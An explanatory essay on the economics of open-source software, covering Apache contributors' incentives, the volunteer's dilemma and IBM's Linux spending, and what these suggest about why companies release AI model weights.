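# The economics of open-source software as a precedent for releasing AI model weights

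## Why giving away software or model weights needs explaining

Open-source software, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, has source code (the text that programmers write and edit) that anyone may use, change and share. Volunteers wrote some of this software and company employees wrote the rest, and users get it for free. Since 2023, a number of companies have done something similar with AI models by publishing their weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that 51% of the 96 models the analyst firm tracked in 2026 were open in some way.

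Giving away software or model weights puzzles economists because somebody has to pay for development, and people who get the result for free do not pay that money back. Developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The products given away can also be very valuable. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users.

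### Expensive to make, nearly free to copy

A million people can run a program without leaving less of it for anyone else, whereas an hour of a surgeon's time spent on one patient is unavailable to others. Economists call goods like the program nonrival. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, describes a nonrival good as one whose first unit is expensive and whose later units cost nothing. His example is the drawing for a General Electric turbine blade, which may take millions of dollars of engineering to produce but can then be photocopied. Model weights also fit this description. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost whose product can then run on any number of machines.

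Romer calls a good excludable if someone with a property right in it can stop others from taking advantage of it. He gives software as an example of a nonrival good that is still excludable, through copy protection or copyright. A public good, such as national defence, is a nonrival good from which the supplier cannot, or does not, exclude anyone. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer* that nonrivalry is inherent in the good, while excludability depends on institutions such as patents and trade secrets. The owner of a closed AI model hardly needs a patent, since it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers.

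Any price for a nonrival good, even zero, causes a problem. Suppose a program costs $120 to write and nothing to copy, and is worth $100, $60 and $20 to three people. At a price of zero, all three use it and together gain $180, which is more than the program cost, but the writer loses $120 and will not do it again. If the writer charges everyone the same price, the best choice is $60. Two people buy it and the writer recovers the $120, but the third goes without, and $20 of value is wasted because the price is above the cost of copying.

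*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a conflict between making the best use of information, including inventions, and giving people a reason to produce it. People make the best use of existing information when it is free, apart from the cost of sending it, but a price of zero gives "no incentive for investment in research". Property rights restore the incentive, but the better they work, the less people use the information. Arrow also noted that without legal protection, a single buyer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little cost.

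Stronger rights do not remove the conflict. Romer gives the example of Intel. However good its patents, Intel could not stay in business by selling each chip for what it costs to make one more, because it also has to recover the cost of the design. Jones explains that in the growth theory for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, inventors charge a mark-up over production cost, and the expected profit funds the search for new ideas.

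Commercial software and closed AI models follow this pattern, but open-source projects and open-weight releases do not. Their owners choose not to exclude anyone, which turns an excludable good into a public one without a tax to fund it. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would contribute to such a good. They found altruism an unconvincing explanation because many of the beneficiaries are well-off people or Fortune 500 companies, and because it would not explain why programmers are more altruistic than people in other industries.

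Nonrivalry does not solve the puzzle either. Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open source, observed in *The Inverse Commons* that heavy use cannot wear out software as grazing wears out a shared pasture. He added that this solves only half the problem, because it does not explain why people do not all wait for somebody else to do the work.

### What the maker releases

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has ten criteria, a few of which matter most economically. The maker must supply the source code in the form a programmer would edit, because the compiled version that most commercial vendors sell is zeros and ones that people can hardly read. Anyone may alter the program and distribute the result, and may sell copies as part of a larger package without paying a royalty. The licence may not exclude any person, group or line of work, including business.

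An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters people can download, regardless of what its maker discloses about its data and training code. The parameters are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Together with some configuration files and the code to load them, they are enough to run the model. People can use a closed model only through its owner's products or paid interface. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters.

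K3's weights do not show how Moonshot made the model. The chip maker NVIDIA's page for K3 lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed". Open-weight releases usually leave out the training code, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), according to a comparison by the Open Source Initiative. The organisation reserves the term "open-source AI" for models that come with the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it.

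The missing parts limit what outsiders can build. They can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, but Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that this gives them far less freedom than source code would. Apple could build its Darwin operating system out of earlier open-source projects because it had their source code, whereas no outsider could have turned Meta's Llama 2 into Llama 3 from the weights alone. The argument is sound, but the cost of training is probably a bigger obstacle than the missing data. An outsider with all of Meta's data and code would still have to pay to repeat the training run, while rebuilding a large program from its source code costs almost nothing.

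Running a model also costs money, because inference, the work of producing answers with a trained model, takes computing power every time. The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion parameters as active at a time, and RedMonk considers the model too large to be practical on a user's own machine. Most users of K3 will therefore rent computing power or go to a hosting provider, a company that runs software or models for customers for a fee. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) Even so, running an open model is often cheaper than using the most advanced closed ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*.

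How much a user gains from free weights depends on how the total cost divides between training and inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a case where training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computing used for answers grows a hundredfold. Users with the weights would avoid paying for one GPT-4-sized training run but still face a much larger bill for inference, so open weights would become less attractive. Developers can also release weights and sell inference. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Alibaba publishes weights and charges customers to run those models on its cloud service.

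The licence determines how much of the market the maker gives up. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows nearly any use, including commercial use, without payment. A restricted licence limits certain users or uses, so it does not meet the Open Source Definition. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the K3 licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Such terms let a maker give the product to most people and still charge the few customers who would have paid the most.

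### The release decision and the investment decision

Three quantities are enough to describe the maker's problem. F is the cost of developing the product. L is the profit the firm would earn by keeping the finished product closed. G, the gain from openness, is everything the firm would earn, directly or indirectly, by opening it. L and G are both measured relative to not having the product at all, and neither subtracts F.

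Take first the release decision, the choice between opening and closing a product that already exists. The firm has spent F and cannot get it back. Opening leaves it with G − F and closing leaves it with L − F, so F drops out of the comparison and the firm should open the product if

G > L.

Lerner and Tirole state the same rule in words. A company should release proprietary code when it expects the release to add more profit on a complementary product than the company would have made on the code itself. They add that the temptation is strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the market for the code, or that has fallen behind the leader and is about to disappear from that market. In both cases L is close to zero, so a modest G is enough to justify release.

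The investment decision comes earlier. Here the firm chooses whether to pay for development at all, and F is money that it can still keep. A firm that intends to open the product needs G > L and also

G ≥ F,

where G is now a forecast, which the firm should mark down for risk and delay.

Releasing a model's weights can earn a company more than keeping them closed, even when the revenue doesn't cover the cost of building the model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model because it expects to earn $150 million by selling access. By the time training ends, a competitor has brought out a better model, and the company now expects only $10 million from keeping its own closed. If it publishes the weights instead, it expects $30 million in extra sales of cloud services. Releasing the weights is the better choice, but the project still loses $70 million, compared with $90 million if the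 model stays closed. The managers would never have started the project if they had foreseen these figures, and they will not build the next model if they expect the same figures for it.

So a release shows that the firm thought G was larger than L, but it is not evidence that openness can pay for development. A company may release one or several good models and then stop. The distinction matters less for much ordinary software. A system administrator who fixes a fault in a web server spends perhaps an afternoon and gets a working server in return, whereas each new AI model requires a training run with a very large F.

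Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, was talking about the decision to invest when he told analysts in December 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *Matt Garman’s AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote*, theCUBE Research's account of the same session, reports that he saw only a limited business model for open weights and expected that somebody would eventually have to charge. His reasoning holds if G is small. Whether it is small depends on what else the firm sells and whom it competes with, which vary a good deal between companies.

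A firm cannot call back a file that thousands of people have copied, so *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models release as irreversible. In each period the firm either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed and retains the option to open it later. Immediate release must therefore be worth more than the profit from staying closed plus the value of that option. In Habibi's model, the value of staying closed also depends on the quality of the best open alternative, since customers will pay less for access if they can get something nearly as good for free.

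What remains is to say where G comes from. The software and model cases turn on five sources:

- Reputation: people who do good work in public can show their ability to employers and investors, and Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argue that open code makes each person's contribution easier to judge.
- Own use: the maker needs the product for its own work, a benefit that belongs in L as well as G, so that it helps to cover F without being a reason to release.
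- Outside contributions: users find faults and write improvements that the maker would otherwise have to pay for.
- Sales of complements: a free product raises demand for something else that the firm sells, as a free operating system does for servers.
- Damage to a rival: a free product can commoditize what a competitor sells, which means making it so freely available that nobody can charge much above cost for it.

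## The Apache web server: programmers who work for reputation and for their own use

The gains that matter most to individual programmers are reputation and software they can use themselves, and both appear in the history of Apache. A web server is the program that sends a site's pages to visitors' browsers. In 1994 Brian Behlendorf, then 21, ran the server for HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine. Like most American sites at the time, HotWired used free software from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Behlendorf and other users wrote patches (small corrections to the code) and posted them to mailing lists.

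According to Lerner and Tirole's case study of Apache, these users grew frustrated because the Illinois staff did not respond to their suggestions. Several of the staff had left to start the browser company Netscape. Behlendorf and six others set up their own mailing list to collect the patches, and in August 1995 they released Apache 0.8. Anyone could suggest a change, but only a smaller group could alter the code. The group also divided the program so that people could work on one part without disturbing the others.

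Apache's share of publicly visible web servers rose from 31% in April 1996 to 55% in September 1999. By November 2000 it was nearly 60%, against 20% for Microsoft's server, according to *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*. These counts exclude servers behind company firewalls, where open-source programs were probably much rarer.

The top 15 developers made between 83% and 91% of the changes to Apache. Work was similarly concentrated in a sample of 3,149 open-source projects, where three quarters of the contributors made a single contribution and the most active tenth wrote 72% of the code. An explanation of why programmers contribute therefore has to cover both a small group that gives a great deal of time and a large group that gives very little.

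### What a programmer gets for unpaid work

Lerner and Tirole assume that a programmer contributes only if she gains from it overall, counting both immediate and delayed benefits. The main drawback is the time it takes. A self-employed programmer gives up paid work, and one who has a job or is studying for a degree may neglect her job or studies. Two immediate benefits can offset this. Fixing a fault may help her in her own job, and the project may be more fun than the work her employer assigns.

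The delayed benefits are career advancement and recognition from other programmers. A good record can lead to job offers, shares in a company built around the software, or money from venture capitalists. Lerner and Tirole treat career concerns and the wish for recognition as one "signaling incentive", because both give a programmer a reason to show her ability. Drawing on the economist Bengt Holmström's work on career concerns, they expect this incentive to be stronger when

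- the people she wants to impress can see her performance,
- her effort has a large effect on that performance, and
- the performance reveals a lot about her talent.

Open-source work shows outsiders more about a programmer's ability than closed work does. They can see who wrote each part, whether that part works, how hard the problem was and whether the solution is clever. With a closed program, they can judge only the finished product, and they don't know how much a supervisor helped. An open-source programmer also makes more of her own decisions, so the result is better evidence of her ability. Apache's website credited every contributor, even people who only reported a fault, and companies such as IBM hired many of the skilled contributors.

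The theory also predicts that volunteers will neglect technical support and easy-to-use interfaces. These mostly help users who can't judge the code, so working on them does less for a programmer's reputation than working on operating systems or programming languages, where other programmers notice good work.

Blatter and Niedermayer (2008), in *Informational Hold-Up, Disclosure Policy, and Career Concerns*, argue that when a talented programmer proves herself inside a company, only her employer sees the proof. In their model only weak programmers leave closed-source jobs, so other firms assume that anyone who wants to move is weak and offer pay to match. Suppose a strong programmer is worth $200,000 a year to any firm and a weak one $100,000. If a strong programmer and her employer split the difference evenly, she earns $150,000. If she had a public record of success from open-source work,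 competing firms would bid her pay up to $200,000. Blatter and Niedermayer use the same reasoning to explain why companies let their staff work on open source. Doing so commits the company to paying good programmers more later, which attracts them to the company.

Lerner and Tirole's three conditions are plausible but don't always hold in a formal model. In the model in *The incentive to participate in open source projects* (Spiegel, 2009), the value of a success depends on how hard employers expect talented programmers to try. Suppose half of all programmers are talented, and a talented one who works hard has a 40% chance of a success that employers notice. Everyone else, including a talented programmer who makes no effort, has a 10% chance. If employers expect talented programmers to work hard, a success raises their estimate that a person is talented from 50% to 80%. If they expect no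 effort, they attribute success to luck and pay nothing extra for it, so nobody has a reason to try. This outcome is always possible in Spiegel's model. Greater visibility can also weaken the incentive, because a talented programmer may then need less effort to get noticed.

### Evidence from wages, surveys and job changes

The Apache Software Foundation, which has overseen the web server since 1999, promotes contributors after a review by their peers. A contributor starts as a developer and can become a committer, then a member of a project management committee, and eventually a member of the foundation or its board. In *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation*, Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2008) used these ranks to test whether reputation raises pay. They surveyed contributors about their wages in 2001 and 2003, and matched the answers to records of contributions from 1998 to 2002.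 The final sample had 147 people in the United States and 360 yearly observations.

The researchers compared each person's pay across years, so that fixed traits such as intelligence could not drive the result. In simplified form, they estimated

log(wage) = personal constant + a × code contributed + b × rank + other factors,

where the other factors included work experience, schooling, changes of job and whether the person's job involved work on Apache. Committers earned about 14% more than people without a rank, and members of a management committee or above earned about 29% more. (Hann and colleagues summarise the range as 13% to 27%, but converting their logarithmic estimates into percentages gives the slightly higher figures.) Contributing more code did not raise pay. Neither did the rank of developer, which takes only one contribution.

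This supports the idea of career signaling but suggests that it works differently. Lerner and Tirole emphasised that outsiders can read and judge the code. The employers in this sample seem to have relied instead on the judgement of other Apache programmers, perhaps because reading a stranger's code takes a lot of time and skill.

Selection could explain part of the premium. Comparing people with themselves over time removes fixed differences in talent, but not changes in it. A programmer who is improving quickly may win a promotion at Apache and a raise at work in the same year, even if her employer has never heard of Apache's ranks. The 147 people are also a small fraction of the 1,301 contributors the researchers first contacted, and those whose careers were going well may have been more willing to report their pay. Hann and colleagues found no significant difference in rank between those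 who answered and those who did not, but they had no wage data for the second group. Committee members may also have learned to lead a project, a real skill that counting lines of code does not measure.

Few programmers mention reputation when asked directly why they contribute. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects hosted on SourceForge and let each choose up to three reasons for contributing.

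| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the software for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Finds the code stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| Wants to improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Feels an obligation after using free software | 28.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |
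| Wants to enhance professional status | 17.5% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Wants a better reputation among open-source programmers | 11.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

About 59% of respondents said they contributed because they had some use of their own for the software, which was the most common motive. Around 40% counted as paid, either because they received money for the work or because a supervisor knew they did it during working hours. Employers were therefore already covering a good part of the cost of this supposedly volunteer software in 2001 and 2002.

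The survey probably understates career motives. Open-source programmers admire generosity, so some may not want to admit to thinking of their next job, and better programming skills also help a career. But the answers suggest that Lerner and Tirole were too quick to play down enjoyment. They found it puzzling that programmers would contribute for fun, since people on a commercial team could enjoy the same challenges. Lakhani and Wolf suggest that volunteers can pick projects that match their skills, while employees often have to take the work they get. More than 61% of the respondents said the project was at least as creative as anything they had ever done. Feeling creative was also much more strongly linked to hours worked than concern for reputation was, although all the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in hours.

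Motives also change with experience. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues revisited the questions of these early surveys in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021) and found that experienced contributors often move towards altruism, while newcomers often move towards career, learning, fun and kinship.

The wage and survey figures allow a rough estimate of whether unpaid work was a good investment. Volunteers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey spent 11.7 hours a week on open source. At the average American programmer's wage of $30.23 an hour, that time was worth about $18,000 a year. A full-time programmer at the same wage earned about $60,000, so the 14% premium for an Apache committer came to about $8,500 a year. For a volunteer who became a committer, the higher pay would make up for a year of unpaid work in a little over two years. For the many contributors who never reach that rank, the investment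 looks poor, and their own use of the software or enjoyment of the work better explains why they contribute.

More recent evidence comes from how programmers behave when looking for a job. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, studied 22,896 users of GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, who moved to another city between 2015 and 2021. About a third changed employer at the same time. If career signaling matters, those who changed employer should have done more public work during their job search than people who moved for other reasons.

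In the 15 months before changing jobs, programmers contributed 11.8% more than the comparison group, relative to the earlier period. The difference peaked at about 24.5% between 10 and 14 months before the move, when they would be preparing applications. After the move, they contributed about 8% less than otherwise expected. The extra work was greatest in the best-paid programming languages. Those who went to Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft showed almost no increase, perhaps because their credentials were already strong.

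Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck convert this into a share of all open-source activity. If a developer changes jobs every 36 months and contributes 11.8% more for 15 of them, job searches account for

11.8% × 15/36 = 4.9%

of the total. They consider this a lower bound, because people also think about their careers when they are not looking for a job. However, they counted only projects with a single author, since employers can easily tell who deserves the credit for those. The figure may be quite different for a shared program like Apache. Most of the extra work also went into projects that other users had not bookmarked or copied, so job seekers added less to the stock of useful free software than the number suggests.

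The increase may also occur because people who are about to leave a job have more free time or are learning skills for the next one. A shift towards well-paid programming languages fits learning about as well as it fits signaling. The estimated effect also falls from 26% to 11.8% once the researchers control for the calendar month and for how long each person has used GitHub. Activity falls after the move, which makes signaling more plausible, though a demanding new job would have the same effect.

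### Own use and the temptation to wait

A programmer who needs a piece of software has reason to write it even without an audience. Apache's first contributors were almost all system administrators with the same problems as Behlendorf. An administrator who had written a patch for her own server could post it with almost no extra effort, and if the group adopted it, she no longer had to add it to each new version herself.

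But other people need the patch too, so each may wait for somebody else to write it. *Economics of Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2001) models programmers who are also users and who decide whether to spend time on a program that everyone can use once it exists. In the simplest version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma, all the users are alike.

Suppose N people want a program that is worth v to each of them. One person can write it at a cost of c, which is less than v, and they all decide at the same time without talking to each other. Someone who writes the program gets v − c for certain. Someone who waits gets v if at least one of the others writes it, and nothing otherwise. If each person writes it with probability p, the chance that none of the other N − 1 people does so is (1 − p)^(N−1). People will leave the decision to chance only if writing and waiting are equally good, which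 means that

v − c = v × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)].

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (c/v)^(1/(N−1)).

Suppose writing a program costs a user half of what the program is worth to them, so that c/v = 0.5. With two users, each writes it with probability 0.5, and the chance that at least one does is 75%. With 100 users, each writes it with probability of only about 0.007, and the chance that at least one does falls to about 50%, even though the program would be worth far more to the group as a whole.

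In Johnson's fuller model, people have different costs and values, and each knows only her own. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* notes that even then, having more developers need not make development more likely, because each is more tempted to wait when more people might do the work.

Volunteers coordinate much better when they talk to each other. If one administrator announces on a mailing list that she will fix a fault, the others can wait, and the group is certain to get the patch without anyone duplicating her work. People also differ in how badly they need a fix, and an administrator whose website is down will probably not wait long for someone else to write it. Apache had both advantages because its users shared a list of problems and ran websites for a living.

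Neither advantage helps when c is greater than v for every user. Suppose a program costs $1,000 to write and is worth $600 to each of 100 people. Together they value it at $60,000, but anyone who writes it alone loses $400, so nobody does. Adding a million more users who value it at $600 would not change this. Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, uses his model to explain why some useful programs never get written. The users could pool their money, but they would need a way to collect it from people who can have the program for free.

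Splitting the program into parts can avoid the problem, but only if people want different parts. If the $1,000 program is divided into ten parts that cost $100 each, and every user values every part at $60, nobody will write any of them. But if each part is worth $300 to a few people, they have a reason to write it, and everyone gets the whole program. Apache's division into separate parts suited this kind of work. Johnson found that whether such a structure increases development depends on if the number of developers exceeds a critical size.

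### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers can also gain a reputation from work that outsiders can examine, and open weights make a model's performance easy to see. But outsiders can learn much less about individuals from weights than from Apache's code. A team produces the weights in a training run, and the file doesn't record who solved which problem. The result also depends heavily on how many chips and how much data the team had, so a good model is weaker evidence of one person's talent than a clever patch is. A laboratory can give its researchers much of the same recognition by publishing a paper under their names without releasing the weights.

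Openness could still help a laboratory to recruit. Blatter and Niedermayer argue that their reasoning also applies to research in universities and private industry. A laboratory that makes its researchers' work public gives up some of its bargaining power over them, which makes the job more attractive to people who expect to do well. Any saving on pay or hiring is part of G, the gain from openness in the release decision. If 300 researchers would each accept $100,000 a year less to work at an open laboratory, the laboratory would save $30 million a year. That could be enough to justify a release, but it would pay for only a small part of a leading model's development.

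An Apache programmer could also choose to give up her evenings, but an AI researcher who wants a reputation still needs her employer to let her use its chips and to pay for the computing power. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, an individual user has little reason to train a leading model, because it would cost far more than it is worth to her. Developers also can't easily split a training run into small contributions, the way Apache's programmers split their work. Individuals can still write tools for running models, or fine-tune small models at a modest cost.

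For a large company, though, a model that improves its own products could be worth more than the cost of training it. Using the model this way would still give the company no reason to release the weights.

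## IBM's Linux and Google's Android: free software that sells something else or weakens a rival

IBM spent heavily on Linux from 2000, and Google gave Android to phone makers, partly because each company wanted to sell complements and weaken a rival.

### IBM's spending on Linux

Linux is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and its other programs. By 1999 universities were using it to turn clusters of Intel processors into cheap supercomputers, and many organisations ran it on their web servers. Wladawsky-Berger (2006), the executive who led IBM's Linux work, recalls that two internal studies launched around the summer of 1999 recommended supporting Linux across all of IBM's products. IBM announced on 10 January 2000 that it would do so.

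In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said the company would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Wladawsky-Berger said IBM had already invested about that much (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*).

Only part of the $1 billion paid for code that anyone could use. Daniel Frye, who ran IBM's Linux Technology Center, said the figure combined the Linux budgets of all IBM's divisions, including training, salaries, research and marketing, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun*. IBM later said the money also covered sales and advertising. Vaughan-Nichols's *IBM and Linux* adds that the company would not say how much went to AIX, IBM's own closed operating system. The full $1 billion was only 1.2% of IBM's 2001 revenue of $83.1 billion, according to IBM's *Annual Report 2002*.

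IBM did not plan to sell its own packaged version of Linux. In IBM's *Annual Report 2000*, Wladawsky-Berger predicted that as Linux spread, customers would pay for services, servers and middleware (software such as databases that connects applications with the systems underneath). About 1,500 IBM programmers were working to make every IBM product run with Linux. In January 2001 IBM (2001) promised more than $300 million over three years for services to help customers install Linux and move their work to it. It also announced Linux versions of several programs it sold. Linux Today's *IBM stays the course as Linux strategy bears fruit* concluded that IBM expected more revenue from middleware and services than from hardware.

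IBM could also give its Linux work away and still earn money on hardware. In late 2000 the Scandinavian telephone company Telia replaced 70 Sun Microsystems servers with a single IBM mainframe running Linux, a deal Wilcox valued at $3 million.

Bill Zeitler, the head of IBM's server business, said IBM had recouped most of the $1 billion within the first year through sales of software and systems. For 2002, IBM reported Linux revenue of $1.5 billion and said the business was profitable overall, according to Datamation. The research firm Gartner estimated the revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to LWN's *CIO Update* (2003). Either figure is less than 2% of IBM's revenue for that year.

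These figures are a poor measure of IBM's gain because they are revenue rather than profit, and some customers who bought Linux systems from IBM would otherwise have bought IBM systems that ran AIX or Windows. If half of the $1.5 billion replaced other IBM sales, and IBM kept 40 cents of each remaining dollar after direct costs, the gain for 2002 would be $300 million. At that rate, IBM would need more than three years to earn back $1 billion. Stacy Quandt, an analyst whom Vaughan-Nichols interviewed, thought that a few mainframe sales could account for much of the return IBM claimed.

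IBM nevertheless had an easier decision than a company that pays for a whole product and then gives it away. Other people had already written most of Linux, so IBM had to pay only for improvements. It also gave up no Linux licence fees, because it did not own Linux and could not have sold it as a closed product. It did risk losing some of its income from AIX.

### Why companies want cheap complements

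The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky explained the logic behind such spending in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as flights and hotel rooms. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore wants the complements of its product to cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which arises when many sellers offer the same thing.

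Spolsky wrote, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." He thought IBM supported open source because IBM was turning into a consulting business, and companies that spend less on software have more money left for consultants.

IBM used the strategy to sell its personal computer and then suffered from it. It published the PC's technical details so that other manufacturers could make memory cards, disk drives and printers for it. Cheap add-ons helped to sell PCs. But Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, had been careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence. Other companies copied the PC and bought the same operating system from Microsoft, and competition between them left very little profit in the computers.

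A small example shows how much a free complement can be worth. Suppose customers need both A, an operating system, and B, a server. Neither costs anything to produce, and if their prices are pA and pB, the number of bundles sold is

Q = 100 − (pA + pB).

One company has a monopoly on A and another has a monopoly on B. The seller of B earns pB × (100 − pA − pB), which is highest when

pB = (100 − pA) / 2.

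The seller of A follows the same rule with the letters swapped. Both rules hold at once only if each company charges 33.3. The bundle then costs 66.7, and each company earns about 1,111.

If A becomes free, the seller of B raises its price to 50. Customers still pay less for the bundle than before, so more of them buy it.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Bundles sold | Profit on A | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
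| Two monopolists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Competition holds A at 10 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 450 | 2,025 |
| A is free | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |

The seller of B gains 1,389 when A is free, so it would pay up to that amount to make A free. That is more than the seller of A's entire lost profit. Two separate monopolists set prices above the level that would maximize their combined profit, because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its price. If competition has already pushed the price of A down to 10, making A free adds only 475 to the profit of the seller of B.

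The seller of B could also buy the company that makes A and charge 50 for the bundle, which would again bring in 2,500. However, the owners of A would want at least the 1,111 they were earning. Writing a free replacement is better if it costs less than that.

IBM was one of several large server makers, so it could not expect to keep the whole gain. If a company earns a share s of all the profit on B, both before and after A becomes free, its gain is

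s × 1,389.

Suppose a free A costs 500 to write. A company would need a share of at least 36% to recover that cost alone. Four companies with 25% each would gain only 347 apiece before paying for A, so none would write it alone, but if they split the cost, each would come out 222 ahead. This helps explain why competitors pay for open-source work together. For example, in August 2000 IBM, HP, Intel and NEC announced a joint laboratory where Linux programmers could test their code on large machines.

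The formula assumes that the total profit on B depends only on the price of A. In practice, an operating system that runs on every brand of server makes it easier for customers to change brands, which pushes server prices down. Spolsky criticised Sun on these grounds. He asked what Sun would have left to charge for, since it supported free software, which made software cheap, and also promoted Java, which lets programs run on any manufacturer's machine.

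The example also explains why a company would want A to cost nothing, but not why it would publish the source code. Microsoft, for instance, gave away its Internet Explorer browser to help sell Windows but kept the code closed.

Publishing the code can bring in other companies to share the work. Spolsky thought Netscape opened its browser for this reason. Publishing also reassures customers that the price will not go up once they depend on the product. Wladawsky-Berger made this argument for Linux in IBM's annual report, stressing that no single company could ever control Linux.

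### Keeping a rival from becoming a gatekeeper

The seller of B may have a reason to support a free A even if it expects no extra sales. Suppose the company that owns A is considering making its own version of B and blocking all others from working with A. The existing seller of B would then lose its profit of 1,111. If it sees a 40% chance of this, it should be willing to pay up to 444 for an alternative to A that removes the danger.

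A free alternative to a competitor's product also takes away profits that the competitor could have spent on expanding into your market. Matuschak writes in *Commoditize your complement* that competitors find this expansion harder when they can't earn as much on neighbouring products.

Netscape's case shows that this defensive motive is different from the wish to sell more, though people often merge the two. By the time Netscape opened its browser's code, Microsoft's browser was already free, so Netscape could not make browsing any cheaper. Spolsky suggests that it was trying to stop Microsoft from completely monopolizing browsers, which could have let Microsoft charge for browsing indirectly by raising the price of Windows. He admits that this part of his argument is shaky and that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with their programmers' plan, so it is possible that nobody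 at Netscape intended the defensive strategy.

A company's motive should also affect how long it keeps paying for free software. A company that wants to sell more servers benefits from a better operating system for as long as it sells servers. A company that only wants to block a rival needs an alternative good enough to keep customers from being trapped, and can cut its spending once the threat has passed.

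IBM gave both reasons in public. It hoped for new sales, and it predicted in its annual report that Linux would stop any vendor from using its own operating system to control customers and software developers. Gerstner said that Sun, the storage company EMC and Microsoft were running "the last big proprietary play" the industry would see for a long time. IBM competed with all three, but according to Frye it earned far more from products and services based on Windows than from those based on Linux, so it had no interest in destroying Windows. It mainly wanted customers to have a choice that Microsoft and Sun did not control.

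Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, reviews the spread of open-source software since the 1990s and finds that it moved profits around more than it eliminated them. Free web servers helped create the commercial internet, which raised demand for databases and other paid software. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, later supported it on its own cloud service. The companies that did well controlled something that remained scarce, such as distribution or the relationship with the customer, while those whose main product had become free lost money.

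### Which companies release code, and when free products win

According to the literature review in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, the reason studies give most often for a company opening its own software is to attract users to closed products it sells alongside. The review includes Fosfuri and co-authors (2008), who examined companies' patents and trademarks, among these studies. Economides and Katsamakas (2006) described a version of this strategy in which a company opens a platform and earns money from closed applications that run on it.

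The review also lists other motives. Henkel (2004) discussed companies that wanted to set a standard or show off their technical skill, and Nagle (2018) found that companies learn from the feedback they receive. Gambardella and von Hippel (2018) pointed out that companies dependent on the same supplier may write an open alternative together to bypass it, much like the four companies in the example above.

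Data on what companies own can show which ones are likely to release code, but it's hard to tell from such data whether they want to sell more of their other products or block a rival. A large server maker has servers to sell and also has the most to lose if another company controls the operating system, so either motive would lead it to support a free operating system.

A free product may fail to displace a paid one even with a large company behind it. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) modelled competition between a commercial operating system and a free one, with Windows and Linux in mind. They focused on demand-side learning, in which a product improves as more people use it.

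Suppose an operating system is worth $50 to each user, plus $1 for every percentage point of the market that already uses it. A commercial system with 90% of the market is worth $140 to a user, and a free system with the other 10% is worth $60. The commercial seller can charge almost $80 without losing anyone. If each system had half the market, the seller couldn't charge anything without losing users. The free system therefore limits what the commercial seller can charge, but the limit is low only when the free system has many users.

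Habit can also keep users from switching software. Spolsky preferred the features of the open-source browser Mozilla to those of his existing browser, but he didn't switch because he was too used to the old one's keyboard shortcut for reaching the address bar. By contrast, he wrote, he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell without noticing any difference. He argued that software makers can turn hardware into a commodity fairly easily, but that hardware makers find it very hard to do the same to software.

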